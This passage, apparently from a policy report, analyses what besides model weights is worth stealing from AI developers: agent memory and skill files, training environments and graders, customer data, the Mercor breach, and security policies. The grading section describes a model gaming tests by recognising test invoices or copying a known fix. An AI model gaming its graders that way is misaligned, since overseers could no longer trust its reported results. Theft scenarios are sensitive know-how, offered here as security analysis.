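4. A language model reads the record and judges whether the agent succeeded. It doesn't have the correct answer, so it can be wrong.
5. The language model then writes several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. Successes provide methods to repeat, and failures provide mistakes to avoid.
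6. The software adds the lessons to the store, where later tasks can find them.

A common way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

For example, suppose the task is to find out why an invoice is wrong by a penny, and the task's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). A note about rounding half-pennies has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and a note about starting the database has (0, 1). Their similarities to the task are 0.96 and 0.60, so the agent would get the rounding note. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a thief who has the text of the notes can recompute them.

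Ouyang and colleagues tested their system on WebArena, a collection of tasks on imitation websites such as a shop and a forum. With memory, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 48.8 per cent of the tasks, compared with 40.5 per cent without it, and needed an average of 8.3 steps instead of 9.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 41.7 to 46.3 per cent.

A wrong note can do lasting damage because the agent keeps reading it. *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains how Anthropic addresses this with "dreaming", in which a model reviews old records while the agent is idle, then corrects and reorganises the agent's notes. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on that work, says that Claude once noted the wrong location for a building while playing a Pokémon game and then repeatedly got stuck. During dreaming, a model compared the note with the record of the game and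 fixed it, after which Claude got through that part.

The same report shows that the amount an agent writes down is a poor guide to how useful its memory is. In 10,000 steps of the game, Claude Sonnet 3.7 created 413 memory files and won one badge. Fable 5 kept only 9 files, mostly strategies, plans and rules it had verified, and won four badges. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from better notes, but a thief would probably still prefer its 9 files to Sonnet 3.7's 413.

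### Which products learn in use

By late 2026, products that learned in use mostly did so by saving text. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for companies that don't want to build agents from scratch, has a memory that carries over between sessions. A feature called dreaming can update this memory automatically, or customers can review the changes first. When Anthropic announced dreaming, the memory was in public beta and only developers in an access programme could use dreaming, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*.

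None of this alters Claude's weights. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights either, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. One reason is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training a network on new material overwrites what it had learned before. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The memory system that Anthropic described in November 2026 still kept Claude's experience outside the weights, though the company may have gone further in unpublished research.

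Google has proposed a network in which some parts adapt quickly while others stay nearly fixed. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Google's prototype, Hope, did better than a standard transformer on several language tests. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI at IBM, doesn't think these results solve the problem of forgetting. He also points out that companies trust a model partly because it behaves consistently from day to day. A model that kept changing could behave differently for different users, which would make it harder to test and secure.

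Some specialised products do update model weights. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that collects a company's prompts, model outputs and user corrections, turns them into training data for the company's own small models, and tests each new version before release. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature from MVTec Software for image recognition in factories.

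Datawizz calls its service "Continuous Learning", but it is closer to what Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* calls continuous training, in which a trigger starts a new training run that produces a separate version of the model. In continual learning, one model keeps learning from new data, and the aim is for it to retain what it learned earlier. Separate versions are easier to secure because the owner can keep a list of every file and its location.

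### Moving memory from one model to another

A stolen text memory is useful only if the thief's own model can learn from it. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer many times, though their aim was to make agents cheaper or better, not to study theft.

*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that learned to play Minecraft by writing small programs and saving them in a library for reuse, without changing the model's weights. *Odyssey* (2024) gave agents a ready-made library and reported that models with 8 billion weights performed about as well as Voyager, which used GPT-4. At least in Minecraft, a good library made up for a large difference between models.

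Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, using a simulated robot arm that agents controlled by writing code. After a task, each agent wrote a skill containing advice, reusable code and an account of what had failed. The researchers gave skills from four closed models to Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and tested it on ten tasks with five random set-ups each. K3 succeeded on its first attempt 12 per cent of the time without a skill and 42 to 66 per cent of the time with one, depending on which model had written it, with skills from Fable 5.1 helping most.

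K3's average run also fell from three hours to between 52 and 101 minutes, and it eventually completed 80 to 94 per cent of the tasks instead of 48. But each skill came from the same task in a different set-up, so another agent had already worked out how to do the job. When Xie and colleagues gave agents a skill from a different task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 30 to 44 per cent on the first attempt, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 60 to 56. Both finished sooner.

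In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) moved a memory in the other direction, from a mid-sized model to frontier models. They had an agent handle simulated customer requests, such as returns and exchanges at a shop. A second agent studied its failures on 16 tasks and wrote instructions to prevent them, as well as rules for tracking unfinished requests. The researchers then gave the finished memory, unchanged, to models that had not helped make it.

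On the shop tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 58.3 to 76.1 per cent and Opus 5's from 72.4 to 87.9. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained about 5 points, which may have been due to chance. These scores include tasks the researchers had used to build or screen the memory, about a quarter of the total, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller. On the 86 tasks they had set aside, the original model still gained 9 to 17 points from nearly every version of the memory.

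A memory made in the same way for airline bookings added 7 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score but only 1 to Opus 5's, because Opus 5 already completed 89.5 per cent of those tasks and made few mistakes that the memory could prevent.

Some studies also compare a borrowed memory with one the receiving model helped to produce. Yang and colleagues developed each skill file much as one would train a neural network. A strong model read batches of scored attempts, proposed a few edits to the file, and kept them only if the score improved on separate test tasks. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a pool of 431 short lessons from programming tasks and gave agents the three most relevant ones for each new task.

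| Study and tasks | Memory moved from | Receiving model | No memory | Borrowed memory | Own memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues, spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1% | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5% | 26.5% | 42.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, programming | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
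| Kim and colleagues, programming | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 51.8% | 54.3% |

A borrowed memory helped in all four cases, but less than the model's own. GPT-5.4-mini got most of the possible benefit from the larger model's file, while the smaller GPT-5.4-nano got very little, perhaps because the advice required abilities it didn't have. The gains for programming are so small that some may be noise. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) swapped complete skill sets between two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and also found that a borrowed set helped, but less than the model's own.

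Skill files can also work in a different scaffold from the one they were developed in. A spreadsheet file that Yang and colleagues developed with GPT-5.5 in Codex raised the same model's score in Claude Code from 22.1 to 81.8 per cent, slightly more than a file developed in Claude Code did. *SkillAdam* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with unaltered files from GPT-5.5, and the smaller model averaged 67.8 per cent on six benchmarks. In Yang and colleagues' results, it averages about 49 per cent without any file.

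A weaker model can write useful memory for a stronger one. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills developed by a model with 4 billion weights raised the score of one with 27 billion from 42.1 to 52.9 per cent on a test with office documents. The smaller model did slightly worse with its own skills than without them, so it had evidently recorded something useful that it couldn't use itself.

These experiments suggest that stolen memories can be useful, but that many aren't worth stealing. Yu and colleagues needed only 16 practice tasks, and Yang and colleagues produced their files with one to four accepted edits. Anyone with a reasonable model and similar tasks could make their own. A thief gains much from a stolen memory only if the experience behind it was slow or expensive to collect, or came from somewhere the thief can't access.

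### Three thefts from one company

Suppose a company has a frontier model that outsiders can't download, and its agents have been learning on the job for a year. One thief copies only the model's weights, another takes only the agents' memory, and a third gets both.

If the experience is text, the first thief has a capable model that has to learn the company's methods again. The second can give those methods to another model, such as the best free one, and the third has the complete system. The published experiments give a rough idea of what each theft would be worth. The robot-task example assumes that the company has Fable 5.1 and the skills it wrote, and that the thief's own model is Kimi K3. The customer-service example assumes that the company has Opus 5 with the memory that Yu and colleagues made, and that the thief is a rival with a model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol.

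| Tasks | Thief's own model | Own model with stolen memory | Stolen weights without memory | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot arm, first attempt | 12% | 66% | 85% | 90% |
| Customer service, shop | 58.3% | 76.1% | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| Customer service, airline | 79.0% | 86.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |

The weights contribute more than the memory on the robot and airline tasks. On the shop tasks the memory contributes slightly more, even though it may have been a few hundred thousand times smaller than the weights. The robot scores come from 40 or 50 runs each, with slightly different set-ups, so only the large differences mean much.

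All three rows concern jobs the thief's own model could already do some of the time. For a dangerous task far beyond that model, the notes would probably help much less. A small model can't design a complicated attack on a computer network just by reading a better model's advice, although it might manage a single step if the memory included working code.

If the company has trained all this experience into the main weights and deleted the notes, the first thief, who takes the weights, also gets the experience up to the date of the copy. The second thief finds no separate memory to take, except perhaps the logs the company trained on, which are useful only to someone who can train a model. The third thief gets little more than the first.

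An adapter falls between these two cases. The 168-megabyte file is nearly as easy to smuggle out as text, but it is almost worthless without the base model. If the company built its adapter for an open-weight model, however, the thief can download the base model for free, so the adapter is the only thing worth guarding.

### Many small copies or one large file that keeps changing

Text memories are hard to guard mainly because so many people have them. A laboratory can restrict its weights to a few servers, but a customer's agent usually needs its notes on the customer's own systems, which may be much less secure. If 1,000 customers have the same skill library, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, at least one will almost certainly leak it that year.

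A thief who gets into one of these systems needs little expertise to take the library. In *SkillCraft* (2026), researchers moved skills by copying the stored files into a new workspace and adding a summary to the agent's instructions. The copied skills typically ran without error 97 to 100 per cent of the time. An outsider may also be able to get some of a memory's contents without breaking in, by questioning an agent that uses it.

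If what an agent learns in use is stored in its weights, the security that protects the weights also protects that experience. This makes the security more important, and harder to provide if the weights change often. Suppose a company runs its model on 50 groups of servers. Four new versions a year would require 200 authorised transfers of the terabyte-sized weight file, while weekly versions would require 2,600. Security staff would have to spot one unauthorised copy among all these transfers, and old versions would accumulate unless someone deleted them.

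Frequent updates help the defender because a stolen copy doesn't include what the company's agents learn after the theft. A thief who wants that later experience has to steal again. If each theft has a 20 per cent chance of detection, the chance of five undetected thefts in a row is only 33 per cent. Frequent updates offer little protection against someone who only needs a model good enough for one attack.

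Giving each customer separate weights would multiply the copies again. A thousand full versions of a terabyte model would take up 1,000 terabytes, while a thousand 168-megabyte adapters would take up 168 gigabytes. Companies would therefore probably use adapters with one shared base model, which would remain the main thing to guard. Google's idea of a network with fast- and slow-learning parts could have a similar effect. Someone who had already stolen the whole model might then need to steal only the small part that had changed.

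### Local knowledge and pooled experience

Most of what agents store today probably has little to do with dangerous capability. A note that a company's finance department rounds half-pennies in an unusual way is useful almost nowhere else. A thief might use notes about passwords or server names to attack the company, but that would be an ordinary data breach and wouldn't give anyone a more capable AI.

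The research gives this objection some support. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) developed skills for working with PDF files in two professional roles. Each skill raised scores by 6 to 12 points in its own role but lowered them by 5 to 7.5 points in the other. Instructions developed for one office job may therefore not help in another, even when both jobs use the same kind of file.

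Kim and colleagues studied programming tasks that an agent solved only with the help of lessons from other types of task. The lessons mostly taught good working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it and testing a change before submitting it. Algorithms and problem-solving strategies accounted for only 5.5 per cent of the benefit. Working habits might make a criminal's agent more reliable, but they are hardly secret, and newer models already have many of them.

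Full records of past attempts were less useful than short, general lessons. In one example, the record included a command that the installed software had rejected, and an agent that followed the record too closely got an error too. A thief who stole a large archive of raw records might have to do considerable work to turn it into something an agent could use.

The objection is much weaker when the work is dangerous. An agent that tests software for security flaws may record the address of one customer's server, which matters only for that customer, but it may also record a new way of combining two minor flaws to take control of a machine, which could work almost anywhere. An agent in a biology laboratory might similarly record which of several published procedures works. A single note about such a technique or procedure could be more useful to an attacker than a vast number of notes about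 invoices.

Guarding the weights would fail more broadly if a company pooled what all its agents learn. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 agents that each do 20 jobs a day, and one job in a million reveals a generally useful technique. A single agent does 7,300 jobs a year, so it would take about 137 years on average to find one. The fleet does 200,000 jobs a day, so it would find one every five days on average, and if the agents share their notes, they can all use it immediately. These figures are invented, but they show how a shared memory could contain knowledge that no individual agent, and perhaps no person, would have found.

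Some evidence suggests that pooling experience helps. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, skills based on the combined experience of several models scored 73.1 per cent, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 per cent for skills based on a single model's experience. Kim and colleagues tested a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of their pool of 431 lessons, and average performance improved with each increase. Because the pool was so small, this is only weak evidence about whether performance would keep improving with millions of lessons.

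Anthropic's dreaming feature already does something like this on a smaller scale. Techzine reports that it can find patterns across sessions and pick up preferences shared by several agents in the same environment. Pooling every customer's experience would be a much bigger step, and many customers wouldn't agree to it because their competitors' agents could benefit from their work.

A stolen pooled memory could spread a dangerous capability only if its lessons concerned dangerous skills, worked outside the organisations where the agents learned them, and were hard to find independently. The thief would also need a model good enough to apply them. If all this were true, the memory could deserve protection comparable to that of the weights, and it would be much easier to carry away. According to 杨, Anthropic tested Claude on 350,000 internal documents containing about 420 million tokens. A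 pooled memory of that length would take up about 1.9 gigabytes, less than 1/500 of a terabyte of weights.

A developer could keep such a memory on its own servers and give each agent only the few lessons it needs for the current task. But a customer with many varied tasks could collect a good part of the memory over time. The developer could also train the most sensitive lessons into the weights and delete the text. Those lessons would then have the developer's strongest protection, but this would take more training and might make the model forget other things.

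## Training environments, graders and private data

To train an agent's experience into its weights, a developer needs reinforcement-learning environments, which give the model tasks to practise on, and graders, which score its attempts. Developers also pay for data they can't collect from the public web, such as problems that doctors and lawyers have written and solved for them. A rival that got hold of this material could use it to train its own model without anyone else's weights.

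### One repair task, sixteen attempts

The billing software that miscalculates a discount can serve as a training task. Suppose its engineers have already fixed the fault, and a company that builds environments buys the code along with its history. (Data companies spend huge sums on buying other firms' code for this purpose, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.) Training then works like this:

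1. The builder goes back to the version from just before the fix, packages it with the software needed to run it, and writes a short description of the fault.
2. The builder adds two sets of tests. The first set fails on the faulty version and should pass after a correct repair. The second set already passes and should continue to, which catches repairs that break something else.
3. The training program makes 16 copies of the package and has the model attempt the repair in each.
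4. The grader runs the tests. It gives an attempt 1 point if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
5. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

A common method for the last step compares each attempt with the average for the group:

advantage = score − average score

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

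Tasks therefore have to be the right difficulty for the model. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter and heard that developers want a model to succeed at a new task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success is 28 per cent in 16 attempts and 92 per cent in 128. Once the model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, a developer may replace the task with harder ones.

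The grader also has to be hard to fool. A model could pass the billing tests with code that recognises the test invoices and prints the expected totals. It could also copy the engineers' own fix if the builder forgot to delete later versions from the project's history. Training would reinforce either kind of cheating. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named such cheating as their main concern about quality, and one founder said preventing it takes many rounds of checking.

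### What a thief would want

| Part | In the billing task | Use to a thief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | The faulty code and the description | Practice for another model, if there is a way to score it |
| Tools | The packaged software, a terminal and a file editor | Saves some setting up, though similar tools are free |
| Tests | The two sets of tests | Score attempts at this task only |
| Grader | The program that runs the tests and checks for cheating | The thief can reuse its checks in other tasks |
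| Record of attempts | 16 transcripts with scores | Worked examples to imitate |

The record of attempts may be the most useful part to a thief with little experience of reinforcement learning. The four successes can be used as examples for training by imitation, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get working. The record is also small, at about 3.6 megabytes for all 16 attempts if each is 50,000 tokens long.

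Many jobs have no simple tests. To train a model to make good slides, for example, a data company might hire consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model then uses to grade the slides. A developer can also train a reward model on people's judgements. A good general-purpose reward model would be useful even to someone who never trains anything, because they could have a model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. If each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being right, and the grader always recognises a right one, then 20 tries give an 88 per cent chance of success. Real graders make mistakes, and the more answers a model tries, the more likely it is that a bad one will get a high score.

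A rubric on a dangerous subject could be harmful even without a model. If biologists write down the correct steps for handling a pathogen so that a grader can check a model's answers, anyone who steals the rubric can read the steps.

### What laboratories pay, and to whom

Barber and Denain collected the following prices, mostly from the people who build or buy environments.

| Item | Price |
| --- | --- |
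| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |
| A contract with one supplier | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars or more per quarter |

Some estimates are far higher. Notes by bayesiansapien (2026) quote Lambert as saying Anthropic and OpenAI pay over $10 million for single environments. Part of the gap may come from differences in what people count as one environment, since a copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. Barber and Denain also cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. That is still much less than laboratories spend on computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research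 computing in 2026.

Many suppliers are new companies that build only environments. Older data companies, such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, can staff a project quickly because they already have large networks of experts. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites one industry count in which four American companies have over 75 per cent of the market. Laboratories also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

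Expert time is a large part of the cost. Mercor pays specialists up to $200 an hour, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, aggregoctt's repost of a TechCrunch interview. Dagher describes a set of simulated companies that 256 Mercor professionals each spent five to ten days building. At the top rate and eight hours a day, their time alone would have cost $2 million to $4 million.

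The start-up Prime Intellect opened a free public library of environments in August 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible beyond* (2025). The company has offered to pay for environments based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and AI research problems. The number of environments in such a library is a poor guide to its usefulness. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many useless copies of websites in circulation, carelessly written with AI and full of bugs. The complaint wasn't specifically about free collections, but they presumably have the same problem. Free tasks are probably best in programming, where public projects already come with tests.

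Using a free environment still costs money. TBPN Digest estimates that a meaningful reinforcement learning run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A criminal group with $1 million could pay for one if it had the staff.

### How much the tasks contribute

Kourabi and Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that major gains in capability now come from putting more computing into reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk goes further and attributes the whole difference between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to post-training, on the grounds that both have the same base model. Even if this is right, it doesn't show how much the environments added, because post-training also includes new methods and worked examples.

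Xiaomi's reinforcement learning run has the same limitation, since the tasks, the computing and the method all contributed to the gain. To isolate the effect of the tasks, a developer would have to train copies of one model with the same method and amount of computing, varying only how many tasks each copy gets or how well people have checked them. Without such a comparison at the frontier, nobody outside the laboratories can say how many points a better set of environments adds. SemiAnalysis claims, in a passage Dagher quotes, that environments from Surge AI "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models, but it gives no figure.

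Prices are indirect evidence of how much laboratories value exclusivity. If a laboratory pays $1.2 million for exclusive rights to an environment when non-exclusive access was available for $300,000, keeping rivals away from it is worth at least $900,000 to that laboratory. The premium may also reflect how many other customers the supplier expected to sell to.

### Selling to rivals

Many environments are not exclusive, so a rival can buy them instead of stealing them. An advocacy group quoted in Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) says that "what once had to be stolen can increasingly be purchased". ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that sell data or environments to Chinese laboratories. It also reports that Chinese laboratories have asked for the exact products Anthropic and OpenAI bought, because they can be fairly sure those products work.

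The size of this trade is uncertain. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* gives Forbes's estimate that six large Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the figure came from two data entrepreneurs, who based it on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers data services in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that there is no separate figure for environments.

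Suppliers depend on these sales to very different degrees. Townhall reports that Chinese laboratories provide at least $50 million of AfterQuery's recurring revenue, an amount ChinaTalk puts at half the total. They provided about 2 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $10 million at the company's rate of $2 billion a year. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive has since said the share is under 1 per cent.

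Some of the training material that Chinese laboratories want is directly relevant to dangerous capabilities. Roko's Basilisk reports that Tencent prepared a request for training data on cybersecurity and self-improving AI, as well as finance. ChinaTalk warns that even ordinary programming environments help a model find flaws it could exploit, and that biology environments could help with designing weapons.

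Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* says China has no comparable data industry and gives this as a reason some Chinese laboratories turn to distillation. But the larger Chinese companies can do the work themselves. Lambert says ByteDance and Alibaba can have their own labelling teams, and that researchers at Chinese laboratories spend much of their time building environments. Ending American sales would therefore raise these companies' costs and slow them down, but probably wouldn't leave them without environments.

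### The breach at Mercor

Suppliers also know much about their customers' plans, because an order for new tasks shows what a laboratory's model can't yet do. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to stop using the data company Scale AI after Meta invested in it, because Google feared that secrets would reach Meta. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale accused a departing executive of taking more than 100 confidential documents to Mercor, including strategies for a large customer.

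In March 2026, Mercor, whose customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, itself suffered a larger breach. On 27 March, a hacking group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services, according to Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite*. The group had first broken into a security scanner to steal the password of one of the library's maintainers. The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but in that time they collected login details from a great many machines.

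A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor. It offered to sell 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and around three terabytes of recorded interviews. If the group's description is accurate, nearly three-quarters of the data was video.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected by the poisoned library, but did not answer specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group got into Mercor's systems, but they don't establish that it had any laboratory's training data.

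Meta indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor, as WIRED reported in *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026). OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Google assessed the damage. Anthropic did not comment to Clubic, though The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says it was also investigating.

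Contractors have the clearest grievance in the Mercor breach. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists at least seven class actions and says the exposed data included biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. The screenshots could also reveal the tasks they were working on. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам* reports that Mercor called the claims speculative and promised to contest them in court.

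Lapsus$ allegedly wanted $1 million for non-exclusive use of the data. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter compares this with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor pays its contractors every day, and suggests the data could have cost many times the asking price to produce. He says outsiders don't know how much of it was training material rather than information about the experts. The low price could mean that the thieves didn't understand what they had, or that little of it was valuable to a laboratory.

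The breach did Mercor no obvious lasting damage. By July it was in talks at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the earlier figure, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Investors evidently expected laboratories to keep sharing suppliers, even though a break-in at one supplier could expose four competing laboratories at once.

### Compared with weights and methods

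Environments do poorly on most of the five tests. A model needs tasks to practise on, but rarely one particular set, so locking up a good set usually delays a rival rather than stopping it. Owners also struggle to keep environments private, because suppliers resell them and thousands of contractors see parts of them. A single contractor can usually leak only a few tasks, but a supplier's servers may hold the whole collection. A theft from those servers could easily go unnoticed, because suppliers routinely send out copies. The Mercor breach became widely known after the thieves advertised it.

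A thief who already has a model can train it further in a stolen environment, which is one advantage over stealing weights. The billing task works with any model that can use a terminal, so a laboratory can add it to its training without changing its model's architecture or starting again from somebody else's weights.

But an environment is of little use without the computing power to train a model on it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that a laboratory spends around $2,400 on computing for each task during training. If 1,000 tasks cost $1,000 each, a laboratory pays $1 million for the tasks and $2.4 million to train on them. A laboratory that stole the tasks would still have to pay for the computing, so it would save 29 per cent of the $3.4 million total, or between 8 and 45 per cent across the usual range of task prices. If it stole the trained weights instead,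 it would save the full $3.4 million and the cost of the base model.

ChinaTalk argues that proven environments save computing too, because a laboratory wastes fewer attempts on faulty tasks. It cites a study in which generating attempts took over 70 per cent of the time in reinforcement learning. The saving must be smaller than that, since the model still has to attempt the good tasks. It also would not make up for a large shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

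A thief's model may also be too weak for the stolen tasks. If it fails every attempt, it learns nothing, however good the grader is. Such a thief might do better with tasks that the leading laboratory has discarded as too easy. If a frontier model solves a task 90 per cent of the time, a weaker model might solve it 5 per cent of the time, which is about right for training. Environments can therefore stay useful to followers after they stop being useful to the laboratory that paid for them.

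An environment is harder than a method to rebuild well from a description. Someone who hears that a rival trains its agents on a copy of Slack can have another copy built for perhaps $300,000, but the description leaves out the long series of corrections that made the grader hard to fool. The people who made those corrections remember them, so much of the know-how stays with the supplier even when exclusive rights protect the product. ChinaTalk points out that a supplier who has sold one environment exclusively can still avoid the same mistakes when building a similar product for a competitor.

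Training environments are therefore valuable to a rival state that has chips and a strong base model. A small group would gain much less, unless it stole a written answer it could use directly.

### Records of real use, and tasks that models write

Some useful data isn't for sale. Companies are reluctant to let AI laboratories see how they do their most profitable work, since the laboratories want to automate it. According to the TechCrunch interview, laboratories get around this by paying people who used to work at those companies.

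A company with a popular product can learn from its customers more directly. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can use its users' data to build training tasks. A programmer who rejects the model's suggestion and writes something different is in effect grading the model for free, and the record contains a real problem, a failed attempt and probably a better answer.

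Suppose such a product has a million sessions a day, and users correct a failure in 1% of them. The company would get 10,000 possible tasks a day, worth $2 million even at the lowest price in Barber and Denain's range. The session count and correction rate are invented, and many of the records would be unusable because the customer hadn't agreed to training or the user's correction was wrong. But a rival with no customers couldn't buy an equivalent set.

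The full archive would be awkward to steal because of its size. At 20,000 tokens per session, it would grow by about 90 gigabytes a day, or 33 terabytes a year, which is many times the size of a trillion-weight model. A thief would do better to take the one per cent the company had already selected for training, about 330 gigabytes a year. The owner can therefore reduce the risk by guarding the selected records as carefully as the weights and deleting them after training.

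The main objection to guarding any of this data is that models can increasingly make it themselves. Suppliers already rely heavily on models. Dagher reports that Mercor spends more on tokens than on its own staff. ChinaTalk expects an environment to lose value as models improve, until a developer might as well have GPT-6 Astra build one.

Using a model to generate training environments works best where a computer can check the result. For example, a model can insert a fault into a working program, and the program's existing tests can then grade attempts to fix it. Training in finding security flaws can also be graded automatically, by checking whether an attack on a practice machine reaches a protected file. Guarding existing environments is unlikely to keep such skills from anyone with a good model and enough computing power, since they could generate their own environments.

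It works less well when the answer has to come from outside the computer. A model can write a thousand questions about how to grow a virus, but somebody has to do the experiment to find out which procedure works. An unpublished set of laboratory results, including the failures, could therefore be worth guarding for much longer than a copy of Slack, even if it fits in a single spreadsheet.

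## What security standards and laws protect besides weights

Few of the rules written for AI companies would require the owner of unpublished biology results to guard them, even if they could help someone make a weapon. Company safety policies and recent AI laws mostly deal with the theft of weights. Older laws on trade secrets and computer crime cover nearly anything valuable, but they usually apply only after someone has taken it.

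### What companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July, describes four situations that call for stronger precautions. The first three are AI that can help people make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that can help them develop new ones, and AI that can automate research. For these, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that neither the use of its products nor "theft of model weights" makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. The fourth is AI that might sabotage important work, and the recommendations for it don't mention theft.

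For known weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For new weapons and automated research, it thinks developers would probably need security close to RAND's WSL4, which should stop most routine operations by leading state hacking groups.

Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations alone. When it introduced version 3.0 of the policy, it explained that some of the strongest precautions might be impossible without collective action (Anthropic, 2026).

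The recommendations leave out a third route to a dangerous model, which is to learn a developer's methods and use them to train one. Elsewhere, the policy allows Anthropic to remove training methods from its published risk reports to protect its intellectual property. But there is no recommendation that developers show a stolen method would be harmless.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of broader security measures it planned to take, which remains on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It planned several clearance levels for staff, and separate permissions for sensitive material including "training techniques and hyperparameters" (hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training). It also planned to monitor access to its most valuable intellectual property and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic's earlier statement,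 *Frontier Model Security*, called for protecting weights "and the research that feeds into them". A company may well guard its methods for commercial reasons even if its main safety policy doesn't mention them.

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with goals for improving its precautions. The October 2026 version sets a goal of hardening the company's internal systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." That could include stealing a training method, although "compromise" could also mean tampering with the training. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of trouble from employees or other AI systems. Such records might show that an engineer copied code from another team's project.

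These are goals rather than firm commitments, and Anthropic has already postponed some work. In May it delayed the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from mid-May to the end of September. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security to see how much that security would reduce productivity, but it hadn't focused on matching physical protection.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks after Anthropic published its first policy in 2023. Google DeepMind's first version, from May 2024, also defined its security levels by how well they kept outsiders from taking a model's weights.

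### A draft standard for the whole laboratory

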